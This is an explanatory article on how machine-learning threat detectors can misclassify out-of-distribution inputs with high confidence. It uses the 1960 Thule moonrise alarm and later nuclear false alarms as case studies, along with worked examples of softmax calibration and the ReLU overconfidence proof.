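# Out-of-distribution inputs and confident misclassification in machine-learning threat detectors

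## The moonrise alarm of 1960 and what a learned detector is

A machine-learning threat detector is a program that sorts sensor readings, such as radar echoes or infrared images, into categories like "missile" and "satellite". Engineers collect example readings, label each with the right category, and use a fitting procedure to find a rule that reproduces those labels, instead of writing the sorting rule by hand. Such detectors can be very accurate on readings that resemble the examples. But they can assign near-certainty to a wrong answer when a reading comes from some other source, which researchers call an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. That matters for a system that warns of attack, because real attacks are rare and objects that nobody thought to include in the examples keep appearing in the sky.

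On 5 October 1960, a new American missile-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising moon, triggering the highest missile alarm level at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado Springs. Engineers had written the system's rules by hand, so the false alarm is not evidence of how learned detectors behave. It is still a good test case because the moon is an ordinary object that the system first detected after entering service. Several popular accounts are unreliable, however, so using the case requires establishing what happened.

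### The radar at Thule

The fullest account is Ray's *History of BMEWS*, a declassified study for the US Air Force's Air Defense Command. BMEWS, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, was a chain of three radar sites in Greenland, Alaska and England. Ray worked from the contractor's final report of 1964 and the command's half-yearly histories, one of which covers the months around the alarm.

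Air defence planners first asked for such a system in 1955, but the Air Force shelved the idea when it saw an estimate of $1.3 billion. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Air Force issued a new requirement, dated 7 November, for three sites, 100 per cent reliability, and at least 15 minutes' warning. BMEWS also had to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but Ray's summary of the requirement does not list the moon as a possible source of false alarms.

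Thule had four fixed antennas, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. Each one sent out two flat, fan-shaped beams, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon, and swept them from side to side every few seconds. Electronics World's *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System* (1960), a magazine article from two months before the alarm, explains why there were two. A missile rising from Soviet territory crosses the lower fan and, seconds later, the upper one, and the radar measures its position and velocity each time. By the second crossing its engines have stopped, so ordinary mechanics determines the rest of its path. A computer can use the two measurements to work out where the missile came from, where it will land and when.

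The plan also included a second kind of radar, a steerable dish that could lock on to a single object and follow it. Ray writes that this tracker was meant to supply better data for predicting impact areas and to reduce the rate of false alarms. Thule did not have one in October 1960 because the Defense Department had capped spending at $822.7 million for the first two sites and the display centre. The Air Force saved money by opening Thule with search radars alone and by cutting the number of fans per antenna from three to two. Crews began building the tracker in the month of the moonrise alarm, finished it in July 1961 and tested it until December.

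The rest of the chain was new too. Ray dates Thule's initial operational capability to 1 October 1960, while NORAD's historical summary for the first half of 1961 gives 30 September and dates the start of fully automatic operation to 31 January 1961. When the Alaskan site reached the same early stage the following summer, staff read warnings off the computer, passed them on by voice or teletype, and entered them into the Colorado display by hand. Thule probably worked much the same way during its first week.

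### 5 October 1960

According to Ray, the moon came over the horizon and into the lower fan, and the NORAD operations centre received an alarm at level five, the highest then in use. A second report, of something in the upper fan, came 20 minutes later. No impact predictions followed either one, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false.

The 20 minutes seems short, because at Thule's latitude the moon climbs at most about 3.4 degrees an hour and needs roughly an hour to get from 3.5 degrees to 7. But the beams had some thickness, and Ray may be counting from the last report in the lower fan to the first in the upper. Either way, the object took far longer than any missile, which would make the same crossing in seconds.

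How could something 240,000 miles away look like a missile at all? The radar's nominal range was 2,500 nautical miles, or about 2,900 ordinary miles. A radar finds distance by timing: it sends a pulse, waits for the echo, and multiplies half the delay by the speed of light, 186,000 miles per second. An echo from the edge of Thule's range takes about 0.03 seconds to come back. For the moon the delay is

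2 × 240,000 ÷ 186,000 ≈ 2.6 seconds,

which is the figure in Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile of Brainerd Holmes, the engineer who had run the BMEWS project. In 2.6 seconds a radar of this kind sends out many more pulses. If the equipment times every echo from the most recent pulse, it throws away all the complete intervals between pulses and keeps only the remainder. Radar engineers call this range ambiguity. Suppose, for illustration, that the pulses leave 0.04 seconds apart. Whatever the remainder turns out to be, it is under 0.04 seconds, and the moon therefore appears somewhere within about 3,700 miles. Neither Ray nor Time gives the real spacing, so the distance that the Thule equipment assigned to the moon cannot be worked out. But the mechanism fits the statement in the profile that the echoes looked just like those of much nearer missiles.

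Scientists already knew that radar could receive echoes from the moon. In April 1961 the Pentagon's research and engineering office, DDRE (1961), remarked that receiving one had been a feat only a few years earlier, but that new high-powered transmitters had made them numerous and strong. The Thule radar was powerful enough to receive them routinely, and nobody had accounted for this in the computer's rules.

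The engineers then repaired the rules with what Ray describes as a permanent fix that kept moon returns from reaching the computer. In *BMEWS*, McManus (1996), a former Thule technician, remembers the device as the "Moon Gater". Operators switched it on when a moonrise was due in one of the radar's sectors, and it shifted the receiver's frequency every second and a half. McManus does not spell out whether the transmitter's frequency moved in step. If it did, the receiver would still be on the right frequency for a missile's echo, which returns within hundredths of a second, but would have changed frequency by the time the moon's echo arrived.

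That fix covered only the moon, and other causes of false reports were likewise fixed only after they appeared. Electrical noise from test equipment and from vehicles driving near the antennas produced false reports in single fans, until the Air Force fitted suppression kits to the vehicles and confined the test equipment to shielded rooms. Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms involving both fans, in Alaska as well as Greenland, until another modification dealt with them in July 1961.

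### The other versions of the story

Most people who have heard of the moonrise alarm have heard a more frightening version. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, wrote that the warning system had indicated a massive Soviet attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent", and that nobody had thought about the moon when specifying how the system should act. The claim about the moon is consistent with Ray's account, but Ray reports an alarm level and no probability. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, repeats the 99.9 percent figure without a source. Somebody may have converted "level five" into a percentage, but this is a guess.

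The figure deserves some suspicion because it resembles the output of a modern learned detector, which does produce numbers such as 0.999. Nothing in Ray's account suggests that the computers of 1960 estimated the probability of an attack the way a learned detector does, so it would be a mistake to cite the moonrise alarm as an early case of machine overconfidence based on that figure alone.

Accounts of the human reaction vary even more, as Wright acknowledges. Time's profile of Holmes describes a "frantic flap" spreading over the continent and bombers poised on the runways. Another Time article, *Actuals*, reviews a television dramatisation in which officers consider using the hot line to advise Washington to retaliate. In Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, an officer named Slemon calls off the alert because he reasons that the Soviets would not attack while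 their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Khrushchev was in New York that week, but that does not establish that anyone at NORAD relied on the fact, and Ray does not mention it.

The number of supposed missiles also varies between accounts. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports dozens, the television version more than a hundred, and McManus's memoir thousands of threat warnings. Ray gives no count. McManus is a useful source on the equipment he worked with, but much less useful on events in Colorado. He writes that the doors of Cheyenne Mountain, NORAD's later underground headquarters, were closed and locked for several hours, but NORAD's own summary shows that the command was still waiting for its hardened centre in 1961.

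The accounts agree on the date, the site, the moon as the cause, and the missing impact predictions, which appear in both the television version and Ray's. Only Ray reports the level-five alarm, but he was working from records made close to the event. The briefing book that accompanies the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) also supports the calmer reading. It cites a formerly top-secret history from 1975 and describes the report of an attack as "quickly understood to be false". An official historian has some reason to play down an embarrassing night, and Ray may well have left out some tense minutes. The claims that officers nearly recommended retaliation, or that bombers stood ready to take off, have much weaker support.

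It is well established that the system could not flag unfamiliar inputs, but that its two separate outputs, an alarm and an impact prediction, disagreed that night. The staff noticed the disagreement and drew the right conclusion from it.

### Rules that come from examples

People wrote every rule in the Thule system, and they had a reason for each. One rule, based on mechanics, calculated an object's path from two fan crossings. Another, added after the false alarm, rejected echoes from the moon. A learned detector instead gets its decision rule by fitting to example data. The small example below uses invented numbers to show the difference.

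Suppose engineers want to sort radar tracks into "missile", "satellite" and "clutter", which means unwanted echoes such as those from meteor trails and the aurora. They gather a few thousand recorded tracks whose true nature they know and label each one correctly to make the training examples. They describe every track by a few measurements, called features. This example uses two, the object's speed in kilometres per second and its angle of climb in degrees. In the training examples, missiles are fast and climb steeply, satellites are slightly faster and fly almost level, and clutter hardly moves.

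Next they choose a general form for the rule. A simple choice gives each label a class score, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. At the start the weights are arbitrary and the scores are useless. A fitting procedure runs through the training examples, measures how badly the scores favour wrong labels over right ones, and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds the weights stop changing much. Suppose they settle here:

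- missile score = speed + 0.2 × angle − 4
- satellite score = 2 × speed − 0.2 × angle − 9
- clutter score = 5 − speed

To classify a new track, the program computes all three scores and picks the label with the highest.

| New track | Speed (km/s) | Climb angle | Missile score | Satellite score | Clutter score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 25° | 7.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 | missile |
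| B | 7.6 | 1° | 3.8 | 6.0 | −2.6 | satellite |
| C | 0.5 | 10° | −1.5 | −10.0 | 4.5 | clutter |

An alarm also needs a threshold. Programs usually rescale the class scores so that they are positive and sum to one, and the largest rescaled score is called the softmax confidence. Track A scores more than 0.99 for "missile". Track B scores about 0.10 for "missile" and most of the rest for "satellite". If the engineers set the alarm to sound whenever the "missile" score passes 0.95, track A triggers it and track B does not. If they lower the threshold to 0.05 because they fear missing an attack, the satellite triggers it too. Lowering the threshold reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms, and no setting eliminates both unless the classes separate perfectly.

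Modern detectors are much larger than this. The usual kind today is a neural network, which may have millions of weights and generally learns its own features from raw radar returns or image pixels in a series of layers. The last step is still commonly the one in the table, where each label gets a score and the detector outputs the label with the highest score.

Nobody told the program what a missile is. Its formulas contain no mechanics, not even the fact that a missile comes down somewhere. They work because the missiles, satellites and clutter in the examples happened to fall in different regions of speed and angle, and they should keep working as long as new tracks come from the same source as the old ones. Statisticians describe that source as a probability distribution and call it the training distribution. The fitted rule consists of nine numbers, none of which records where the examples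 lay. Given a speed and angle far from those of any training track, the program still computes three scores with the same arithmetic.

The program returns whichever of the three labels has the highest score. This makes it a closed-set classifier, meaning that it must give every input one label from a fixed list. The alarm threshold does not remove this constraint. If a strange object's "missile" score falls below the threshold, the system raises no alarm and in effect treats the object as harmless.

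The label "clutter" can cover anything that is neither a missile nor a satellite, but the program learns what clutter is only from the examples somebody recorded. A detector trained in September 1960 would have had meteor trails and aurora under that label and quite possibly no moon. The list in the 1957 requirement had a similar gap, because it was limited to what its designers thought to include. A learned detector is limited instead by what its designers recorded. This is an improvement if the data are broad, since recordings will contain many oddities that nobody would have thought to write down, but it does not close the gap.

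At Thule, the missing impact prediction gave the staff a reason for suspicion. A detector that returns a label and a confidence gives no comparable warning sign unless somebody builds one in. Borning observed more generally that the computer systems of the 1980s, including artificial intelligence, typically would not indicate that something had gone wrong and that they were past the limits of their capabilities.

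Suppose engineers train a detector on labelled examples of missiles, satellites and clutter, and then an object of a kind absent from those examples crosses the beam. The detector may label it an attack. It may label it as something harmless, which would have been fortunate for the moon but disastrous for a new type of missile. Or, if its designers have provided for this, it may raise an unknown flag, which marks the input as unfamiliar, in place of a label or alongside one. A wrong label with high confidence and no flag is a silent misclassification. Which of these outcomes should a warning centre expect, and how much can designers raise the chance of a flag?

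## What counts as an out-of-distribution input

An unknown flag is only useful if people agree on which inputs deserve one. The usual definition compares the training distribution with the distribution that a new input comes from, each taken over pairs (x, y) of a reading x and its correct label y. The input is out of distribution if the two differ. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, write the condition as

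P_train(x, y) ≠ P_test(x, y),

where "test" covers whatever the model meets after training.

This definition concerns where a reading came from, and not how strange it looks. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, show the difference with a small example. Suppose a familiar measurement follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A second source produces values in a much narrower bell curve around the same mean, with standard deviation ε. For radar, think of a faulty receiver that reports very nearly the average speed for every track. One way to judge how ordinary a reading looks is its probability density, which measures how thickly the training source packs its readings around that value. The average logarithm of this density is

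- for familiar readings, −½ log 2π − ½
- for readings from the second source, −½ log 2π − ε²/2

Since ε is small, the second figure is higher, so the faulty receiver's readings look more ordinary, on average, than the genuine ones. Zhang and Wischik point to the same effect in real images, where a model fitted to small photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher density to photographs of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles.

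Telling two sources apart requires comparing the probability density of a reading under each. With ε = 0.1, the density at exactly 0 is ten times higher for the faulty receiver than for the working one, while at 0.5 it is about 24,000 times lower. Even at 0, a fault may still be unlikely. If one reading in a thousand comes from a faulty receiver, a ratio of ten raises the probability of a fault to only about 1 per cent. The comparison also requires a description of the other source, which is unavailable when that source is an object nobody has encountered before.

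Not everyone uses the term this way. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines OOD inputs as the whole region of the input space outside the familiar part. This definition is easier to picture, but it leaves out the faulty receiver. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) counts an input as OOD only if its correct label is missing from the training list, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that most research uses the term in this sense. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that the ambiguity may lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

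For a warning system, the broad definition seems safer to start with, because a detector can fail on a known missile seen through a worn sensor as well as on an unfamiliar object such as the moon. Taken literally, though, the definition covers too much. If a country doubled its satellite launches, the proportions of the classes would change, and so would the distribution, even though each track would still look like those in training. Checking tracks individually could not detect that change and would not need to. The cases that matter here are those in which the new source produces readings unlike those in training.

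### Rare, changed, new and altered inputs

A rare input need not be OOD. Suppose one in five thousand missiles in the training data climbs at a very shallow angle. The next such missile is an outlier, but it still belongs to the training distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an input like this does not necessarily indicate a change of distribution. Even so, the detector may get it wrong because it had so few examples to learn from. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) give the example of a traffic sign that appears in too few training images for a self-driving car to learn it properly.

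Covariate shift occurs when a known class changes its appearance. P(x), the distribution of readings, changes while P(y | x), the probability of each label given the reading, stays the same. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a model trained on pictures of dogs on grass that is then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is still "dog". Hodge and colleagues list several causes: sensors degrade, their mountings start to vibrate, the weather is more extreme than the designers planned for, or one piece of software uses Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit.

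Semantic shift occurs when an input belongs to a class the model was not trained on, so none of the model's labels is correct. In *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a kangaroo, which a driving system trained on city streets may never have encountered. In *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026), researchers gave image classifiers microscope images and pictures of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art. The classifiers had not been trained on either class, and they assigned images from both to many unrelated labels. Covariate and semantic shift can also occur together, as when a driving system trained only on daytime scenes without bicycles encounters a bicycle at night. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes, with driving at night as an example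 of covariate shift and an unknown bicycle as an example of semantic shift.

Whether the moon's echo is a covariate shift or a semantic shift depends on the list of labels. If the labels are "missile", "satellite" and "clutter", the moon belongs under "clutter", and its first appearance is a covariate shift. If the engineers have split "clutter" into "meteor trail" and "aurora", no label fits, and the same echo is a semantic shift. The distinction affects what people expect of a detector. Yang and colleagues write that a model should normally cope with covariate shift and decline to answer only when the class is new. They make an exception for high-risk tasks such as reading medical images, where a model may do better to reject anything that departs from its training data. Missile warning is certainly a high-risk task, but declining to answer is also risky there.

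An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often only slightly, to make the classifier get it wrong. Yang and colleagues count these as covariate shift.

Whether an input is OOD is a separate question from whether the detector misclassifies it. A detector can misclassify a familiar track, and it can label an OOD input correctly by luck or because the new object resembles the right class. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues on these grounds that very good results at spotting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety, because a safety monitor needs to catch errors.

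### Unforeseen events

For a learned detector, what matters is whether the moon was in the recordings, and not whether anybody had thought about it.

Suppose engineers had recorded the Thule radar's echoes for a year before fitting a detector, and had labelled every echo that came from neither a missile nor a satellite as clutter. The recordings would have included many moonrises, so the moon would have been in distribution even if nobody on the project had thought of it.

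Conversely, designers can foresee an input but have no examples of it. Hodge and colleagues distinguish the domain in which designers intend a system to work from the part of that domain the model has adequately learned, and they note that some data are too expensive or too dangerous to collect. A mass nuclear attack is an extreme case, because designers of warning systems plan for one but have no recording of one. Test launches supply real tracks of single missiles, but hundreds of missiles arriving together exist only in simulations. Whether a real attack would be in distribution depends on how good those simulations are, which remains untested.

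### Near and far

Researchers also call OOD inputs "near" if they closely resemble the training data and "far" if they hardly resemble it. This distinction doesn't specify which kind of resemblance counts.

*OpenOOD* (2022), a set of standard tests, calls a dataset near if only its classes are new, and far if its general appearance has obviously changed too. For a classifier of handwritten digits, it counts pictures of clothing as near because they have a similar style of background. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) instead uses the probability that a classifier confuses the new data with a familiar class. It places the same clothing far from the same digits, because the logarithm of that probability is about −7.2, or less than one chance in a thousand if the logarithm is natural.

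How far out of distribution an input is also depends on the training set. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measure this distance with CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, instead of relying on human judgement. By their measure, photographs of house numbers are at a middle distance from one family of training sets and far from another.

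Distance can also be measured between the features a neural network has learned. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds that inputs from an obviously different domain tend to lie far from the training data in these features, while new classes from the same domain stay close. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, and then gave it images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', because the training task did not require telling cats from dogs. Distance in these features separated the dogs from images of the three trained classes barely better than chance.

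Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that even perfect knowledge of the training distribution would not be enough to reliably identify out-of-distribution inputs. An input is only one representation of an object, and engineers could have chosen another that carries exactly the same information. Changing the representation squeezes some readings together and spreads others apart, which changes their density.

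For example, suppose a radar tracks similar objects that appear equally often at every distance from 1,000 to 4,000 kilometres. Measured by distance, no track is more unusual than any other. Now suppose engineers record echo strength instead, which falls with the fourth power of distance. Echoes from distant objects are weak and close together in strength, while echoes from nearby objects are strong and more spread out. The change-of-variables formula divides the old density by the local rate of stretching, so the density at 4,000 kilometres becomes 4⁵ = 1,024 times the density at 1,000. A program that flags low-density readings would now flag the closest objects as anomalies, although the objects themselves have not changed.

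Whether the moon is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a warning radar depends on the features used to compare it with missiles. The moon differs from a missile in size, distance and composition, but the radar does not measure composition, and range ambiguity can bring the moon's apparent distance within missile range. As Wright points out, the radar correctly detected something big coming over the horizon in the right place for a Soviet attack. Judged on a single fan, the moon's echo might be near OOD, or might even fall among the missiles. If the features include the time between the two fans, which was 20 minutes for the moon and would be seconds for a missile, the echo is very far from the missiles in feature space.

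### Five cases

Four later events and one hypothetical illustrate which inputs count as out-of-distribution. The accounts of the real incidents do not describe any learned detector, so the question in each case is whether the input would have been out-of-distribution for one.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, blames a realistic training tape mistakenly loaded into the live computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the story of the wrong tape a distortion. In its account, test software that simulated an attack somehow passed into the regular warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. In both accounts, the data described the kind of attack that the system existed to report.

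Whether an input is OOD depends on its probability distribution, not on whether it came from a simulator or a real sensor. Engineers have to use simulations to train a detector on large attacks, so the exercise data would come from the training distribution. A perfect OOD detector would therefore be correct to accept it. The officers learned that there was no attack by checking the satellites and radars.

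The false warnings of June 1980 arose after the sensor analysis. According to Borning, a chip failed in a computer that relayed its results from NORAD to other command posts. The computer constantly sent test messages in the same form as attack messages, with a zero for the number of missiles, and the failing chip corrupted the zeros. On 3 June the missile count at the Strategic Air Command jumped from 2 to 200. Six days earlier, according to a Pentagon chronology published by the National Security Archive, one display had briefly shown 2,020 missiles and another 9,000.

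A detector that classified radar or infrared readings would have received normal readings throughout and correctly reported nothing. A second detector trained on the messages might well flag 9,000 missiles as unfamiliar. But an ordinary error-detecting code would catch the error more reliably and with less effort, and Borning notes that these messages had none.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 is a much better candidate. A new satellite system reported several missile launches from the United States. Forden explains that the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight towards the sensor. The designers had foreseen this kind of problem and had the satellites look towards the edge of the earth at a glancing angle, instead of straight down, so that reflections from clouds or snow would be less likely to look like launches. But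 the system had entered service only the year before, and Forden thinks this may have been the first time the alignment occurred. If so, a detector trained on the system's own recordings would have had no example of it.

Sunlight had therefore been foreseen as a kind of input, but this instance was still OOD, and it was harmless. OOD detection is meant to catch such inputs. The glints resembled missile flames closely enough to fool the system, which suggests that they were near OOD, at least in the quantities that the system used. After a few years of recordings, the same glints could have been familiar clutter.

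On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews tracked a large rocket launched from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Its flight resembled that of an American Trident missile sent to blind Russian radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. If a detector's labels describe objects, "large rocket" was the correct label, and the error concerned the rocket's purpose, which a radar echo does not reveal. A detector might have flagged the launch as out-of-distribution, because Forden calls it the largest research rocket ever launched from the island, and the recordings used for training might have held nothing quite like it. But the flag would have told the Russians only that the launch was unusual, which would also be true of a surprise attack.

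Now suppose the unfamiliar object is a new type of missile. One historical model is the Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS), which put its warhead into low orbit instead of sending it along a high arc. In the invented three-label example, fast and nearly level flight produces the label "satellite", so a closed-set classifier could easily classify such a weapon as a harmless satellite. A perfect OOD detector would flag it, provided that the training examples contained nothing similar and the weapon crossed the radar beams. According to Fandom's article on BMEWS, FOBS could approach the United States from the south, where those radars could not detect it. The OOD detector would then receive no input to flag.

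Even if it worked perfectly, OOD detection would address only one kind of false warning, in which something missing from the training data reaches the sensors and the classifier labels it an attack. The sunlight in 1983 was such a case, as the moon in 1960 would be for any detector trained without moonrises. Convincing simulations, faults downstream of the sensors, and correctly identified rockets with peaceful purposes need other remedies, such as independent sensors, error checks and advance notice of launches. Five well-known incidents are too few, and too far from a random sample, to show how common each kind of false warning is. A perfect OOD detector would also flag a new type of missile, so a flag alone could not justify cancelling an alarm.

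## Why a classifier can be certain about something it has never seen

A learned detector attaches a confidence score to each label, but nothing in how it computes that score forces the score to fall when it scans an unfamiliar object. The score sometimes does fall, but operators can't rely on low confidence to flag unknown objects. For one common kind of neural network, there is a proof that confidence rises towards 100 per cent as an input moves far enough from the training data.

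### What softmax confidence measures

The rescaling that turns class scores into confidences is called the softmax function. With K labels and scores s_1 to s_K, label k receives

p_k = exp(s_k) ÷ [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_K)],

where exp(s) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. The softmax confidence is the largest of these values, and with only two labels it reduces to

confidence = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−gap)],

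where the gap is the higher score minus the lower. A gap of zero gives 0.5 and a gap of 4.6 gives 0.99.

If we remove "clutter" from the invented scoring rule for radar tracks used earlier, only "missile" and "satellite" remain. We can then multiply the speed and climb angle of track B, the satellite, by the same factor, which moves the input outward along a straight line through a familiar track.

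| Factor | Speed (km/s) | Climb angle | Satellite score | Missile score | Gap | Confidence in "satellite" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 1° | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5° | 13.5 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 15.2 | 2° | 21.0 | 11.6 | 9.4 | 0.9999 |
| 3 | 22.8 | 3° | 36.0 | 19.4 | 16.6 | 0.99999994 |

No training track is close to the last two rows. If the examples contain only missiles and satellites, none could be, because an object moving faster than about 11 kilometres per second escapes the earth's gravity. A meteor can reach 15 kilometres per second, which is too fast for a satellite in orbit. Yet the program classifies this object as a satellite with far more confidence than it did the real satellite.

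Softmax uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the confidence unchanged. Even if the scores did measure how well each label fits, the confidence would show only how much better one label fits than the other.

A classifier can be right to report high confidence in a label for an input unlike any it has seen, provided that one of its labels must be correct. Suppose satellites and missiles are equally common, and a certain reading has a probability density of 10⁻³⁰ among satellites and 10⁻³⁴ among missiles. The reading is extremely unlikely from either, but if the object must be one or the other, it is 10,000 times more likely to be a satellite. A perfect classifier would therefore assign "satellite" a probability of 0.9999. Because this probability assumes that one of the two labels is correct, it doesn't indicate whether the object is something else.

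### Calibration

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, if it labels 1,000 test tracks with a confidence of about 0.9, about 900 of those labels should be correct. Large networks are often too confident, even on familiar inputs. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper about stopping outsiders from copying a classifier, reports a median confidence above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. A confidence of 0.9999 from such a network is therefore slightly below the median for an ordinary picture.

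A common fix is temperature scaling. Engineers divide every score by the same number T, called the temperature, and choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled examples kept out of training. With T = 2, track B's gap shrinks from 2.2 to 1.1 and its confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.75.

Confidence matches accuracy only for the mixture of inputs on which the engineers measured it. Suppose another 1,000 tracks arrive, also with a confidence of 0.9, and all of them come from an object that no label describes. Every new label is wrong, so accuracy at that confidence level drops from 90 to 45 per cent, although the detector has not changed. No temperature could calibrate the detector on the new object alone. A three-label detector's confidence is the largest of three values that sum to one, so it is always at least a third, while its accuracy on objects outside the list is zero.

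Recalibration can work if the right label is on the list and only the appearance has changed, but it needs labelled examples from the new conditions. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) fitted a classifier's temperature on the shifted images used for the evaluation to get an upper limit on how well it could decide when to abstain. They called this classifier an oracle, and the methods they compared with it could not use those images for fitting. A warning centre would not have labelled examples of an object it was seeing for the first time.

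### The proof for ReLU networks

The invented rule becomes more confident with distance because it is a plain weighted sum. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of neural networks has the same problem, even though neural networks compute far more complicated functions.

ReLU networks are named after the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. They alternate layers of weighted sums with layers of these units.

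1. For any given input, each unit is either on (passing its number through) or off (giving zero). As long as no unit switches, every layer is a weighted sum of the layer before it, and the whole network collapses into one weighted sum per label, plus a constant. The switching points divide the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own weights. Mathematicians call such a function piecewise linear.
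2. Multiply an input by a growing factor α, and it moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave one and later come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must at some point enter one that it never leaves.
3. Inside that last region, each label's score is a fixed slope times α, plus a constant. In the invented example the scores are 15.0α − 9 for "satellite" and 7.8α − 4 for "missile". The label with the steepest slope ends up ahead, and its lead over each of the others grows without limit.
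4. As the leads grow, exp(−gap) shrinks to zero for every rival label, so the softmax confidence of the leader tends to 1.

The result requires that no region give two labels exactly the same weights. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak. It fails where the network's output is constant, because all the weights are then zero, but they find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it otherwise. The result also holds only for "almost any" starting input, because two labels tie for the steepest slope in a few exceptional directions.

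The winning label depends on the direction in which the input is scaled. Scaling up track A, the steeply climbing missile, makes the invented rule certain of "missile" instead. The theorem does not specify which label wins or how far out an input has to be before the classifier becomes certain.

Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because it divides a gap that grows without limit by a fixed number. In the example, reaching a confidence of 0.9999 requires a factor of about 2, or about 13.5 with T = 10. A confidence threshold fails for the same reason. Whether engineers reject every input below 0.95 or below 0.9999, a sufficiently distant input will pass.

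Not every classifier has this problem. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each training example contributes a bump to the scores, and the bump fades with the squared distance from that example:

s_k(x) = Σ_l w_kl · exp(−γ · ‖x − x_l‖²).

Here x_l is a training example, w_kl its weight for label k, and γ controls how quickly the bump fades. Far from all the examples every score is close to zero, so every label gets close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. If A is the largest total difference in weights between any two labels, then every label's value lies within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training example reaches

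(1/γ) · ln[A ÷ ln(1 + Kε)].

For three labels with γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, that distance is about 2.9. The classifier gives any input farther out than this a confidence of between 32 and 35 per cent for each label, so a simple threshold would catch it. Hein and colleagues described obtaining a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

They also tested how far from the training data an input must be in practice, and found that the distance can be quite small. They generated images of random noise, multiplied the pixel values by a growing factor, and recorded the smallest factor at which a network reached 99.9 per cent confidence. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, 9.9 for one trained on CIFAR-100 (photographs of a hundred kinds of object) and 28.1 for one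 trained on photographs of house numbers.

### Inputs with a maximum

The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, but sensor readings are bounded. A pixel has a maximum brightness, and a radar receiver saturates. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not apply directly to images, so they clipped the scaled noise to the valid pixel range. Between 98.7 and 99.9 per cent of the clipped images, depending on the network, still received more than 95 per cent confidence.

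At a factor of 8.1, clipping pushes about 88 per cent of the values to the maximum, which leaves a nearly white image with darker specks. That is a valid image, and a badly overexposed camera might produce something like it. Hein and colleagues had scaled each image until the network was almost certain, so the percentages show that a network can still be almost certain when values are confined to a limited range, but not how often ordinary noise makes it so.

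Preprocessing can further limit where the theorem applies. If a program rescales every radar return to the same total strength before classifying it, multiplying the return by a factor doesn't change what the classifier receives. The whole line in the proof shrinks to a single point, so the proof doesn't apply to that detector. Engineers call this rescaling "normalisation", but they also use the word for subtracting a fixed average and dividing by a fixed spread. The proof still applies to a detector that does this, because an extreme reading stays extreme.

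Many newer networks also normalise their intermediate values, using a step called layer normalisation that rescales the numbers in a layer to have an average of zero and a standard spread. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that one such step, anywhere in the network, keeps the expected output bounded however far the input is from the training data. They also showed that without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In their experiments, small networks fitted to simple curves continued the local trend in a straight line beyond the data, while the same networks with one normalisation step levelled off.

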